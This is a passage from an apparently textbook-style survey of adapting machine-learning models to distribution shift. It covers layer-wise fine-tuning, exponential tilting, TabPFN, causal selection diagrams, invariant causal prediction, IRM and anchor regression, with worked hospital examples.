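Adjusting the last layer can't correct some shifts. Suppose the first layer of a network measures how far an oxygen reading falls below 92 and outputs 0 for anything higher. If a new sensor reads three points high, a patient with a true level of 90 gets a reading of 93 and a patient at 96 gets 99. The first layer outputs 0 for both, so no change to the last layer can separate them. Moving the first layer's cut-off to 95 fixes the problem.

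Lee and colleagues proved a general version of this for small networks. If a reversible linear distortion is applied to the inputs, changing the first layer can always undo it, but changing the last layer sometimes can't. If the inputs stay the same and the outputs change by a constant factor, changing the last layer can always correct for it. They link this to the idea that a shift often changes only one causal mechanism, so only the matching part of the network needs to change.

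Their experiments mostly agree. They fine-tuned one block of layers at a time while freezing the others, then compared fine-tuning the best block with fine-tuning the whole network. The table gives accuracy on the target distribution in per cent.

| Shift | Unadapted | All layers | Best block | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged CIFAR-10 images | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First |
| New varieties within each class (Entity-30) | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle |
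| Renumbered classes (CIFAR-Flip) | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last layer |
| Hair colour no longer linked to gender (CelebA) | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last layer |

On medical images from a new hospital, where the main difference was the lighting, a transformer scored 86.2% without adaptation. Tuning only its first layer, the embedding layer, raised this to 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for tuning every layer and 90.1% for tuning only the last. On satellite images from new regions and years, tuning the last three blocks worked best.

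On damaged images, tuning only the first block helped even with one labelled image per class, though its advantage over tuning the whole network shrank as labels were added. But Lee and colleagues also used held-out target labels to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop training, so they used more labels than those counts include. Finding the best block by trial takes still more labelled cases and a separate run for each block.

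They therefore also tried an automatic rule, which gives a larger learning rate to layers whose gradients are large relative to their parameters. It came close to tuning only the best block on most tasks but reached only 87.7% accuracy on CIFAR-Flip. A hospital that knows it has a new scanner could instead start by tuning the first layers.

The harm from tuning every layer may depend partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Lee and colleagues used Adam in their main experiments and found smaller differences between layers with a variant, AdamW. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) argues that Adam is responsible for failures in adapting CLIP with a few examples, and that plain stochastic gradient descent succeeds at the same task.

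### Reweighting frozen embeddings

Some operators can't change any parameters, for instance because several applications share the same network. For this case, Syed and Khan (2026), in *Rethinking Test-Time Training*, propose changing how much each labelled example counts. They start with a distribution P₀ over embeddings z and tilt it using a score s(z):

P(z) = P₀(z) × exp(λ × s(z)) / Z

λ sets the strength of the tilt, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Of all the distributions with the same average score, this one departs least from P₀, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P₀ gives every labelled example the same weight, the new weights are proportional to exp(λ × s(z)).

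Taken literally, the paper's prediction rule averages the classifier's outputs over this distribution, which would give every new image the same prediction. In the experiments, Syed and Khan instead compute a prototype for each class, which is a weighted average of its labelled embeddings, and assign a new image to the class with the most similar prototype. The score is the frozen classifier's confidence in its prediction for the example.

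Suppose the embedding is a single number, and three labelled pneumonia scans have values of 8, 7 and 3 with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With equal weights, the pneumonia prototype is 6. With λ = 2, the weights become 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, and the prototype moves to about 6.6. If the prototype for healthy scans stays at 1, the boundary halfway between the two moves from 3.5 to 3.8. The label for a new scan with a value of 3.7 therefore changes from pneumonia to healthy. This is an improvement if the third scan was a poor example of pneumonia, but not if pneumonia often looks like that at hospital B.

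Syed and Khan tested this on five-class tasks, using embeddings from DINO, a network trained on unlabelled images. The table gives percentage accuracy for two sets of photographs.

| Labelled examples per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, equal weights | 53.9 | 66.6 | 74.7 | 82.5 | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-FS, tilted | 55.5 | 69.3 | 78.3 | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| mini-ImageNet, equal weights | 42.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 | 71.8 | 74.1 |
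| mini-ImageNet, tilted | 44.9 | 57.5 | 68.1 | 74.5 | 77.0 |

Extra labels helped far more than tilting. Going from one example per class to four added over 20 points, while tilting never added more than 4. The tilted figures are slightly optimistic because they use the λ that worked best for each number of examples.

The gain with one example per class is puzzling, because a weighted average of one embedding is that embedding, so reweighting the labelled examples can't change the prototype. The gain may be due to chance or to a variant of the method that also uses the unlabelled test images. The paper's comparison with other methods raises another doubt, because it lists the 4-example and 8-example results as results for 5 and 10 examples. In that comparison, fitting an ordinary last layer did better than tilting, with 81.3% against 78.3% in the first case and 87.1% against 83.8% in the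 second.

Tilting also depends heavily on the frozen network. With embeddings from a different network, JEPA, its accuracy on CIFAR-FS stayed below 36% even with 16 examples per class, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Syed and Khan describe another possible score, the log of the probability that the frozen classifier gives to an example's true label. It seems badly suited to concept shift, because the examples that contradict the old classifier are then the most informative, and this score gives them less weight. With λ = 1, an example whose true label got a probability of 10% has a ninth of the weight of one whose label got 90%. Automatic feature reweighting instead gives more weight to examples whose true label got a low probability.

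The paper calls the method "arguably the first" of its kind, but its components are older. In *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues had already used tilting to make training samples resemble a new task. *LE-GDA* (2026) lists several earlier methods that classify with frozen CLIP features and a few labelled examples, including one that uses a prototype for each class.

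### Giving the new cases to the model as input

A tabular foundation model takes labelled rows as part of its input, so new rows can change its predictions without changing its parameters. This is called in-context learning. TabPFN, the best-known example, reads a table of labelled rows and one unlabelled row, and outputs a probability for each possible label. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, describe this as an approximation to Bayesian prediction:

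p(y|x, D) = ∫ π(y|x) p(π|D) dπ

D is the set of labelled rows, and π is a possible joint distribution of inputs and labels. The model averages the predictions from every π, weighting each π by its probability given D.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that hospital B uses the usual laboratory code, in which 1 means pneumonia, and a 10% chance that it uses the reverse. Either way, 5% of results are wrong. Before any labels are available, a patient with a 1 has an 86% probability of pneumonia. If one patient with a 1 turns out to be healthy, the probability for the next patient with a 1 falls to 34%. If that patient is also healthy, it falls to 7%.

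TabPFN learns to make such predictions from artificial data. For version 2, the developers generated about 130 million datasets, each from a randomly drawn structural causal model, and trained the network to predict the hidden labels in each. The models' equations can be small neural networks or decision trees, so they cover many kinds of relationships between variables. The latest version that Zhang and colleagues mention is TabPFN-3.5.

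The formula assumes that all the labelled rows come from one distribution. If hospital B adds two of its own patients to ten from hospital A that fit the usual code, the usual code still comes out as more probable. In the example, each row multiplies the odds between the two codes by 19 in one direction or the other, so two new rows can't outweigh ten old ones. Hospital B could leave out the old rows, but it would then lose any information in them that still applies.

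### Training on causal models that change

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) deals with this by changing the artificial data. It lets the relations in each causal model change over time and gives the network the time period of each row. This trains the network to infer how a relation has been changing and predict how it will change next.

Suppose an ageing sensor reads one point lower each year, and hospital B has labelled patients from the past three years. A model that pools all three years would correct for the average error, while one that follows the trend could allow for the sensor dropping another point next year. In the tests, the model moved its decision boundary over time and extrapolated shifts further into the future than existing models did. If the hospital replaced the sensor next month, the old trend would no longer apply, and the model would need labelled patients from after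 the change.

TAFFY (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains on sudden differences as well. Half of its artificial tasks combine rows from up to four environments. Some environments differ by label shift, covariate shift or a change in P(X|Y), and others by a change in the mechanism of one or more inputs. The network doesn't learn which row came from which environment.

TAFFY had the best average rank on all eleven benchmark suites, six for classification and five for regression. The suites are general collections of tables, so they test prediction on new tables rather than recovery from a shift. TAFFY also has a new architecture, which may account for part of the gain. Its training never directly changes the label's mechanism, so a new definition of pneumonia would be unlike the interventions TAFFY was trained on.

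A network that learns from causal models can still use non-causal relations. In *Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction*, Xu, Mameche and Vreeken (2026) gave TabPFN data from a chain in which X causes Y and Y causes Z, and had it predict Y. Its predictions were accurate at first but failed when they changed how Y produces Z. Their own model, TabOrder, learns an order for the variables and predicts each one only from those before it. It stayed accurate because it used X and ignored Z.

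If X is age, Y is pneumonia and Z is the oxygen reading, this is the new sensor example again. The new sensor would not harm TabOrder, but only because TabOrder would ignore the reading even while the sensor works, and for most patients the reading predicts pneumonia far better than age does.

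## Using causal diagrams to tell which predictions survive a shift

Someone who knows what has changed at hospital B can work out which predictions still hold, instead of discarding the oxygen reading everywhere as TabOrder does. This relies on an assumption that *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls the independence of mechanism and input. The process that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how common the cause is, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In the paper's example of gene splicing, genetic sequences differ between species, but the cell machinery that splices them is probably much the same in all species.

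In the pneumonia example, the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism:

P(age) × P(pneumonia | age) × P(reading | pneumonia)

A new sensor changes P(reading | pneumonia) but not the other two factors. The network's predictions still go wrong, because it estimates P(pneumonia | age, reading), which depends on both the risk at each age and the behaviour of the sensor. A causal diagram with a square pointing at whatever has changed shows which conditional probabilities stay the same. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) calls such a diagram a selection diagram.

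### Reading the diagram

The test uses d-separation, a rule for working out from a diagram which variables carry information about each other. It depends on how the arrows meet at each variable along a path, and there are three possibilities:

- A chain, age → pneumonia → reading. Older patients have lower readings because more of them are ill. Among patients with the same diagnosis, age makes no difference, so knowing the diagnosis blocks the path.
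- A fork, cough ← pneumonia → reading. Patients who cough have lower readings, again because more of them are ill. Knowing the diagnosis blocks this path too.
- A collider, pneumonia → reading ← faulty sensor. Ill patients are no more likely than healthy ones to get a faulty sensor. But once a reading is low, learning that the sensor is faulty makes pneumonia less likely. Knowing the reading, or anything the reading affects, opens a path that was closed before.

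Colliders are the least intuitive of these. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate them with two independent coins. If someone reports that at least one coin shows tails, the coins are no longer independent, because if one shows heads, the other must show tails.

A set of features S d-separates the label Y from the square if it blocks every path between them. P(Y|S) is then the same in source and target, so S is an invariant feature set. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) calls such a set "S-admissible".

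Suppose the square points at age, as in the retirement town. The only path is square → age → pneumonia, and knowing the age blocks it. Age passes the test, alone or with the reading, but the reading alone fails. Dropping a feature can therefore make a predictor less stable. Say that at hospital A, pneumonia affects 20% of the over-65s and 7.5% of younger patients, and that 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a low reading. If 20% of hospital A's patients are over 65, a low reading there means a 47% probability of pneumonia. In the retirement town, where 70% are over 65, it means 61%, although the sensor and the risk in each age group are the same. If the network also uses age, the probability is 67% for older patients and 39% for younger ones at both hospitals.

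If the square has an arrow into the reading instead, the reading is a collider between the square and pneumonia, so any set that includes the reading fails, while age alone passes.

If the square points at pneumonia, no variable lies between them, so no feature set can pass the test. But pneumonia still affects the reading in the same way, so the label-shift correction can repair the predictions.

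Any set that passes the test is invariant, but the test can reject an invariant set if two changes cancel out. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) also gives a shortcut for cases where no hidden variable affects two recorded variables and the label's mechanism is unchanged. The shortcut starts with all the features and removes each direct effect of the label whose mechanism has shifted, along with everything downstream of it. The remaining features form the largest invariant set.

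### Predicting from causes and from effects

Even a causal diagram with a single arrow suggests which kind of shift to expect. If the inputs cause the label, as age affects the risk of pneumonia, a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X), so the result is covariate shift. If the label causes the inputs, the independent parts of the joint distribution are P(Y) and P(X|Y). Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where the intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. If people start writing more 7s, the 7s look the same as before, which is label shift.

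The causal direction also matters when adapting from unlabelled inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that if the inputs cause the label, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so extra unlabelled inputs can't improve an estimate of it. If the label causes the inputs, they may help, for example when each class forms its own cluster. A re-analysis of results from three earlier studies supported this. Tent, which adapts a model by making its predictions more confident, makes more sense when the label causes the inputs, since it tends to move the boundary between classes away from regions where inputs are dense.

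These pairings are only tendencies. A new scanner changes P(X|Y) even though the disease causes the image, so the result isn't label shift. A network that takes both age (a cause) and an oxygen reading (an effect) can face either kind of shift or a mixture. Sometimes the two kinds coincide. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that if the inputs determine the label with certainty, P(Y|X) stays fixed even when the class proportions change. Label-shift methods are often the better choice in that case because they work with a few class proportions instead of high-dimensional inputs.

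Selection can also create an association between an input and the label when neither causes the other. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts readmission for heart failure and takes severe asthma as an input. The two diseases are independent in the general population, but admission is a collider because both diseases lead to it, and the training data contain only admitted patients.

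Suppose 20% of people have severe heart failure, whether or not they have asthma. A specialised hospital admits everyone with either disease and one in ten of the rest. Among its patients, 71% of those without asthma have severe heart failure, compared with 20% of those with asthma, so asthma looks protective. At a hospital that admits everyone, the figure is 20% in both groups. Butler and colleagues correct for this by weighting each training case by 1 divided by its probability of admission. Patients with neither disease would then count ten times, which restores the 20% figure for people without asthma. But calculating these weights requires data on people the hospital did not admit.

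For photographs, the variables in the diagram are the factors behind the image rather than its pixels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, assume that each image comes from core factors, such as the shape of an animal, and non-core factors, such as the background, and that only the core factors determine the label. Across environments, the mechanisms that produce the image and the label stay fixed, but the association between shape and background varies.

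P(Y|X) can still change. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of wolves and huskies, and a blurred outline in the snow fits both equally well. If 90% of the wolves and 10% of the huskies were photographed in snow, the probability that the animal is a wolf is 90%. In a collection where both appear in snow equally often, the probability is 50%. Running the graphical test on real photographs is harder, because nobody records the core factors separately.

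### What leaving out a feature costs

An invariant feature set may leave out information that is still useful. Kostin and colleagues give a regression example in which the resulting increase in error can be calculated exactly. Y is a number, and the error is the average squared difference between the prediction and Y.

- Y = X₁ + X₂ + U
- X₃ = Y + U₃ + t
- X₄ = Y + U₄

X₁ and X₂ cause Y, and X₃ and X₄ are effects of Y. The noise terms U, U₃ and U₄ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The offset t is 0 in the source distribution, where the models are trained, and positive in the target. In the paper, X₁ and X₂ also rise by t, but Y rises with them, so this changes none of the errors below.

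The best prediction from the causes alone is X₁ + X₂. It omits only U, so its error is 1 for any value of t.

Adding the stable effect X₄ helps because X₄ − X₁ − X₂ equals U + U₄, a noisy measurement of the missing term U. Since U and U₄ have the same variance, the best guess for U is half of this measurement. The remaining error is (U − U₄)/2, whose variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

Using all the variables gives two noisy measurements of U, and the best estimate of U is a third of their sum. In the source distribution, the error is (U − U₃ − U₄)/3, with variance 3/9 = 1/3. In the target, X₃ contains an extra t, so the prediction is too high by t/3 and the mean squared error becomes 1/3 + t²/9.

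| Features used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and stable effect | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 | 3.11 |

The full model's error, 1/3 + t²/9, reaches 1/2 when t² = 1.5, so the full model is best until t is about 1.22. Its error reaches 1 when t² = 6, so it still beats the causes alone until t is about 2.45. The noise terms have a standard deviation of 1, so these are not small shifts. A diagram shows that X₃ has shifted but not by how much, and the better choice of features depends on the size of the shift.

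X₃ is as informative in the target as it was in the source, but the model has the wrong offset for it. A linear model with the right offset would have an error of 1/3 at any t. Here we can find that offset from unlabelled inputs, because X₃ − X₁ − X₂ averages 0 in the source and t in the target. But this calculation depends on the diagram. If X₃ and X₄ had both risen by t, we could not tell from the inputs alone whether two instruments had changed or Y had.

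For a classifier, the crossing points would differ, because an error in a score changes the predicted class only if it moves the score across the threshold.

### Removing arrows instead of features

Leaving out a feature also discards the information it carries through mechanisms that haven't changed. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, therefore mark individual arrows, calling an arrow an unstable edge if its effect may differ between environments. They prove that a prediction is stable if the label's own mechanism is stable and no open path from the chosen features to the label contains an unstable edge. In their framework, every stable predictor disables the unstable edges, but the methods differ in how much else they remove. They sort the methods into three levels: conditioning, intervening and computing counterfactuals.

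Conditioning means choosing which features to use, as in the graphical test, and sometimes it requires adding one. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model meant to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital that supplied the data often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but the data did not record this. The arrow from asthma to intensive care is unstable because it depends on hospital policy. If intensive care had been recorded, using it as an input would have blocked the path through that arrow. The model could then have estimated each patient's risk without intensive care, which is what a doctor deciding on admission needs to know.

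Intervening is useful when no choice of features works. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, consider a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which nobody recorded, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, and this prescribing policy differs between hospitals. Aspirin is a collider on the path

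square → aspirin ← smoking → cancer

so using it as a feature opens the path. Using chest pain opens it too, because pain is an effect of aspirin. The only invariant feature set is the empty one, which means giving every patient the average risk.

Their alternative, graph surgery, calculates the risk as if someone had assigned aspirin without regard to smoking. This deletes every arrow into aspirin, including the one from the square:

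P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The "do" marks the hypothetical assignment. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer, and that among patients taking aspirin, 50% of those with cancer and 5% of those without it have pain. For a patient who has pain despite taking aspirin, the two products are 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the probability of cancer is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%.

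An ordinary classifier also learns how aspirin prescriptions relate to cancer. If hospital A prescribes aspirin to 50% of patients with cancer and 20% of the rest, because more of the cancer patients smoke, the classifier estimates a 74% chance of cancer when the patient takes aspirin. That is correct at hospital A but too high at a hospital that prescribes aspirin regardless of smoking, where the correct estimate is 53%. Graph surgery gives 53% at both hospitals, which is too low at hospital A.

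Counterfactuals are more precise than interventions because they can remove one arrow into a variable and keep the others. Suppose paracetamol lowers a patient's temperature by one degree everywhere, but hospitals differ in how readily they give it to patients with pneumonia. The software can add a degree to the temperature of everyone who took the drug and otherwise ignore the prescription. The corrected temperature no longer depends on paracetamol but still depends on pneumonia, whereas intervening on temperature would have removed both arrows. This correction requires a stronger assumption, because we must know how the drug acts on temperature. Source data are always enough to learn a predictor based on conditioning, but they may not be enough to learn one based on interventions or counterfactuals.

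In practice, a stable model can have larger typical errors than an unstable one, even after a shift. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared the two on 17,379 hours of bike-rental records, treating each season as an environment and predicting the square root of the number of rentals from the weather. The stable model used only humidity and wind speed, while the unstable one also used temperature. In the season used for training, the median squared error was 41 for the stable model and 37 for the unstable one. In other seasons, the stable model averaged 58 and the unstable one 51, but the unstable model's errors ranged over 105 points and the stable model's over only 35. The unstable model was therefore better in a typical season, though the stable one would suit someone whose main concern is a very bad season.

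### One pattern with several explanations

Suppose the input that differed in Butler and colleagues' fictional sepsis case was heart rate, which sepsis raises, and that the second hospital recorded higher heart rates. At least four explanations would fit, and each would need a different fix.

| What differs at the second hospital | Where the square points | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| More older patients, who get sepsis more often | Age | None if the model is accurate at every age, otherwise importance weighting |
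| Sepsis is more common at every age | Sepsis | Label-shift correction, by age group if necessary |
| The monitors read high | Recorded heart rate | Recalibrate the measurements |
| The hospital admits only sicker patients | Admission | Weight cases by their probability of admission |

In the story, the monitors were the cause. If they read eight beats too high, a patient whose heart beats 95 times a minute gets a reading of 103. Importance weighting, which the investigators tried first, would give more weight to old cases with readings around 103. But those patients did have heart rates around 103, so the reweighted model would still make predictions for the new patient as if their heart rate were 103. Subtracting eight beats from each reading fixes this, and the hospitals could measure the difference without any diagnoses by putting both hospitals' monitors on the same few patients.

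Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same ambiguity can arise with any amount of data. They imagine a treatment trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where language proficiency scores differ. Proficiency doesn't affect the outcome, but it depends on age, which does, and neither city has recorded age. If New Yorkers have a different mix of ages, the results may need reweighting. If the mix of ages is the same but New Yorkers learn language skills earlier, the results apply unchanged. Both explanations fit the same data, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the two cities.

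### When the diagram is wrong

The guarantees assume a correct diagram, no hidden common causes (or a diagram that includes them) and a complete shift set.

An arrow drawn backwards can reverse the result of the test. Suppose someone draws square → reading → pneumonia, with the second arrow backwards. Using the reading then appears to block the path, so the network passes the test but fails at the hospital with the new sensor. Hospital A's records may not expose the mistake. Schölkopf and colleagues note that with only two variables, data can't determine the direction of the arrow without further assumptions, for example that the noise is added to the effect. Data from several hospitals can help, and some methods use them to learn stable features, but those data only show which relations held despite the differences between those hospitals.

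For most real problems, the diagram is partly guesswork. Subbaswamy and colleagues, who proposed graph surgery, also tried it on the bike-rental records with a diagram they considered plausible. Graph surgery had the lowest error in three of eight tests. In the third season of the second year, its error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for ordinary regression on all the features.

Hidden common causes can make even a direct cause of the label unreliable. Suppose a vaccine halves everyone's risk of pneumonia. Without it, the risk is 4% for people who are careful about their health and 12% for others, and nobody records who is careful. At hospital A, only careful people get vaccinated, so 2% of vaccinated patients have pneumonia. At hospital B, everyone is vaccinated and half are careful, so 4% do. The vaccine works equally well at both, but a model that learned the 2% figure at A is wrong by a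 factor of two at B. In the diagram, vaccination is a collider between the square and the unrecorded carefulness. Hidden causes can also make it harder to choose among invariant sets. According to Kostin and colleagues, d features can have up to 2^(d/4) invariant sets that can't be enlarged, which is 1,024 candidates for 40 features.

Leaving a variable out of the shift set is also an assumption, because a missing arrow from the square means that the variable's mechanism is the same in both environments. In the linear example, suppose X₄ also rises by t without anyone knowing. The model that uses the causes and X₄ then overestimates Y by t/2, and its error becomes 1/2 + t²/4. At t = 2 this is 1.5, worse than the error of 1 for the model that uses only the causes.

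*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) shows how much a correct assumption of this kind can help. In a simulation, a few causes determined the label, and many other variables tracked those causes in the source but moved in the opposite direction in the target. A model restricted to the label's Markov blanket (its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects) reached an R² of 0.82, while a model that could use every variable scored −15.89. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

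That success depends on P(Y | Markov blanket) staying the same. It did in the simulation, where the blanket contained only causes. In the pneumonia example, the blanket also contains the oxygen reading, so a new sensor would make a model built this way unreliable.

Drawing an arrow from the square to every variable avoids false assumptions, but Pearl and Bareinboim point out that it also treats the two environments as having no mechanism in common, so nothing learned in one can be carried over to the other. When only a few arrows are in doubt, Kostin and colleagues keep every feature set that might be invariant and use a few labelled cases from the target to choose among them.

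## Learning predictors that hold across environments, and testing them

When nobody knows enough to draw the diagram, labelled data from several environments can partly replace it. If a relation between features and label was the same at every hospital so far, it may also hold at the next one. The methods that look for such relations run during training, so they are for the network's manufacturer to use, not hospital B. They require a record of which environment each case came from, but not of what differs between the environments.

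### Testing every feature set

Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016, searches for the direct causes of the label:

1. Choose a set of features and fit a model that predicts the label from them, using the data from all environments together.
2. Test whether the model's errors have the same distribution in every environment, and reject the set if they differ by more than chance would explain.
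3. Repeat this for every possible set of features, including the empty set.
4. Output the features that belong to every set that passed.

Suppose the manufacturer has records from hospital A, from the retirement town, and from a hospital whose new sensor gives a low reading to 40% of healthy patients instead of 10%. With a yes-or-no label, the test is whether patients with the same features have the same risk everywhere. The table gives the share of patients who have pneumonia.

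| Feature set | Hospital A | Retirement town | New sensor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all patients) | 10% | 16% | 10% | Fails |
| Age (over 65 / younger) | 20% / 7.5% | 20% / 7.5% | 20% / 7.5% | Passes |
| Reading (low) | 47% | 61% | 18% | Fails |
| Age and reading (over 65, low) | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails |

Only one set passes, so the method correctly outputs age. Without the retirement town's hospital, it would output no features. The other two hospitals have the same prevalence, so the empty set would also pass, and it shares no features with the set containing age.

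The method's guarantee assumes that the label's mechanism is the same in every environment, that no hidden variable affects both the features and the label, and that the model has the right form. The set of true causes is then invariant, and a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. When that set passes, the output contains only true causes. So with a probability of at least 95%, every feature in the output is a true cause, even if there are only two environments and they are similar. Because the method is this cautious, its output often omits causes or is empty. If one hospital defines pneumonia differently, there may be no set that passes, which would at least show that an assumption is wrong.

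The search also becomes expensive quickly, since 20 features have about a million subsets and 40 have about a trillion.

To predict a label, a manufacturer doesn't need to know which features cause it. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) predict from a set of features whose joint relation to the label is the same across the known environments. The set may include stable effects of the label as well as causes. They prove that this gives the smallest worst-case error over all new environments in which that relation still holds. A manufacturer can't confirm from the old data that it will hold, but they believe no useful guarantee is possible without such an assumption.

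A worst case may never happen, so they also compared average errors. In their example, Z is an effect of the label, with Z = γY + noise, and the strength γ varies randomly around zero from one environment to the next. A regression on the pooled data gives Z some weight c, because the values of γ in a few training environments rarely cancel out. Averaged over new environments, Z has no linear relation to the part of Y that the other features leave unexplained, so the weight only raises the average squared error, by c² times the average of Z². If γ varies around some other value, Z is useful on average, and leaving it out lowers the average error only if γ varies enough.

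### Training a network to ignore unstable features

A scan has no short list of features to choose from. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead trains a network to construct features that are invariant. It divides the network into a part φ that computes features and a classifier w that uses them. With Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

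minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ φ), provided that w is the best classifier for φ in every environment

This condition is hard to enforce, so the practical version treats the network's output as a score, multiplies it by a number w that is fixed at 1, and adds a penalty:

Σ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ × (dRₑ(w × φ)/dw)² ], with the derivative taken at w = 1

The derivative is zero if making all the scores in that environment more or less extreme would not reduce the loss there.

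Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of patients with a metal token on their scan from two hospitals. Of these patients, 80% are ill at the first hospital and 60% at the second. Ordinary training predicts 70% for all of them, which corresponds to a score of 0.85. The derivative is then 0.85 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.085 at the first hospital and +0.085 at the second. These cancel in the total loss, so ordinary training doesn't change the prediction. But the penalty adds their squares, which gives 0.014, and a large λ pushes the network to rely less on the token. A network that gives every patient a score of 0 has no penalty either, so setting λ too high can greatly reduce accuracy.

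IRM provably finds the invariant features in some linear models if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in 2021 that, in one such model, IRM needs more environments than there are unstable features. Otherwise, a classifier can satisfy IRM's condition and still use unstable features. For non-linear networks, they found that IRM could fail badly unless the new data resembled the training data, which is when IRM is least needed.

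How the environments differ matters, as well as how many there are. In *From Training to Deployment*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) show that IRM fails to detect an unstable feature whose offsets in three environments are −1, 1 and 1, but detects one with offsets of 1, −1 and 0. They attribute this to IRM's sensitivity to squared offsets, which are equal in the first case.

IRM can also enforce the wrong kind of invariance. Hospital A and the referral centre differ only in prevalence, but a low oxygen reading means a 47% probability of pneumonia at Hospital A and 77% at the referral centre. A method that requires this probability to be the same everywhere would penalise relying on the reading, even though the label-shift correction could correct the predictions exactly.

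Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three causal structures, each with its own condition for what should stay the same across environments. When the label causes the features, as here, the distribution of the features among cases with the same label should stay the same. When the features cause the label and a hidden variable affects the features, the distribution of the label given the features should stay the same, which is IRM's condition. When a hidden variable affects both the label and some of its effects, the overall distribution of the features should stay the same. Their method measures how far a network violates each condition while still predicting well, and shifts weight towards the condition the network can satisfy. This can work only if the training environments differ enough to distinguish the structures.

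### Choosing how much protection to buy

Anchor regression, by Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, is a compromise between using every feature and using only causes. It needs an anchor, which is a recorded variable that nothing else in the diagram affects, such as the hospital. With hospitals as the anchor, it fits a linear regression that minimises

(variance of the errors within hospitals) + γ × (variance of the average error between hospitals)

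Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression. A larger γ puts more weight on having the same average error at every hospital, as invariant causal prediction requires.

Suppose one model has a within-hospital variance of 4 and average errors of +1 and −1 at two equally large hospitals, so its between-hospital variance is 1. A second model has a within-hospital variance of 6 and no average error at either hospital. With γ = 1, the totals are 5 and 6, so the first model is better, but with γ = 3, the totals are 7 and 6, so the second model is better.

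For linear systems, the method minimises the worst-case error over new environments whose shifts have the same directions as those in the training data and are up to √γ times as large. With γ = 4, it protects against shifts up to twice as large as those in the data. The guarantee holds even if there are hidden common causes. It also holds if the hospital affects the label directly, which would invalidate invariant causal prediction.

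The protection covers only directions in which the training hospitals already differed. If they all used the same make of sensor, no value of γ prepares the model for another make. The guarantee also covers only shifts in level, such as a sensor that reads three points low, and not changes in how strongly one variable affects another. Someone has to choose γ, either by guessing how large future shifts will be or by leaving some hospitals out of training and testing on them.

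### Auditing a model that is already trained

All three methods require the manufacturer to fit a new model. Vlontzos and colleagues instead test which features an existing model relies on, using data from at least three environments. For each feature, they replace its values with values from a reference environment and record how much the model's output changes on average. They then compare these average changes across the other environments by dividing the variance of the changes by the square of their mean.

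Suppose replacing the oxygen reading changes the predicted probability by an average of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08 at three hospitals. The mean is 0.04 and the variance is 0.0008, so the reading scores 0.5. If replacing age changes the probability by an average of 0.03 at all three, age scores 0.

In their linear model, features that cause the label score 0 and unstable features score above 0. This holds only if the causes have the same distribution everywhere, so in the retirement town, age itself could appear unstable. Small shifts are also hard to detect, because halving an already small shift divides the score by about 16.

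On bike-rental records, the method recovered six of the eight features that Vlontzos and colleagues counted as causal. Temperature differed by 6 to 9 degrees between the periods they compared, so the score would tend to mark it as unstable, although warm weather probably does make people cycle more.

### Sixteen tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the main promise of this research on 16 classification tasks. The tasks used tabular data about people and covered health, employment, education, social benefits and voting. Each dataset divided naturally into old and new environments, such as different regions or types of insurance.

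They sorted the features of each task using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
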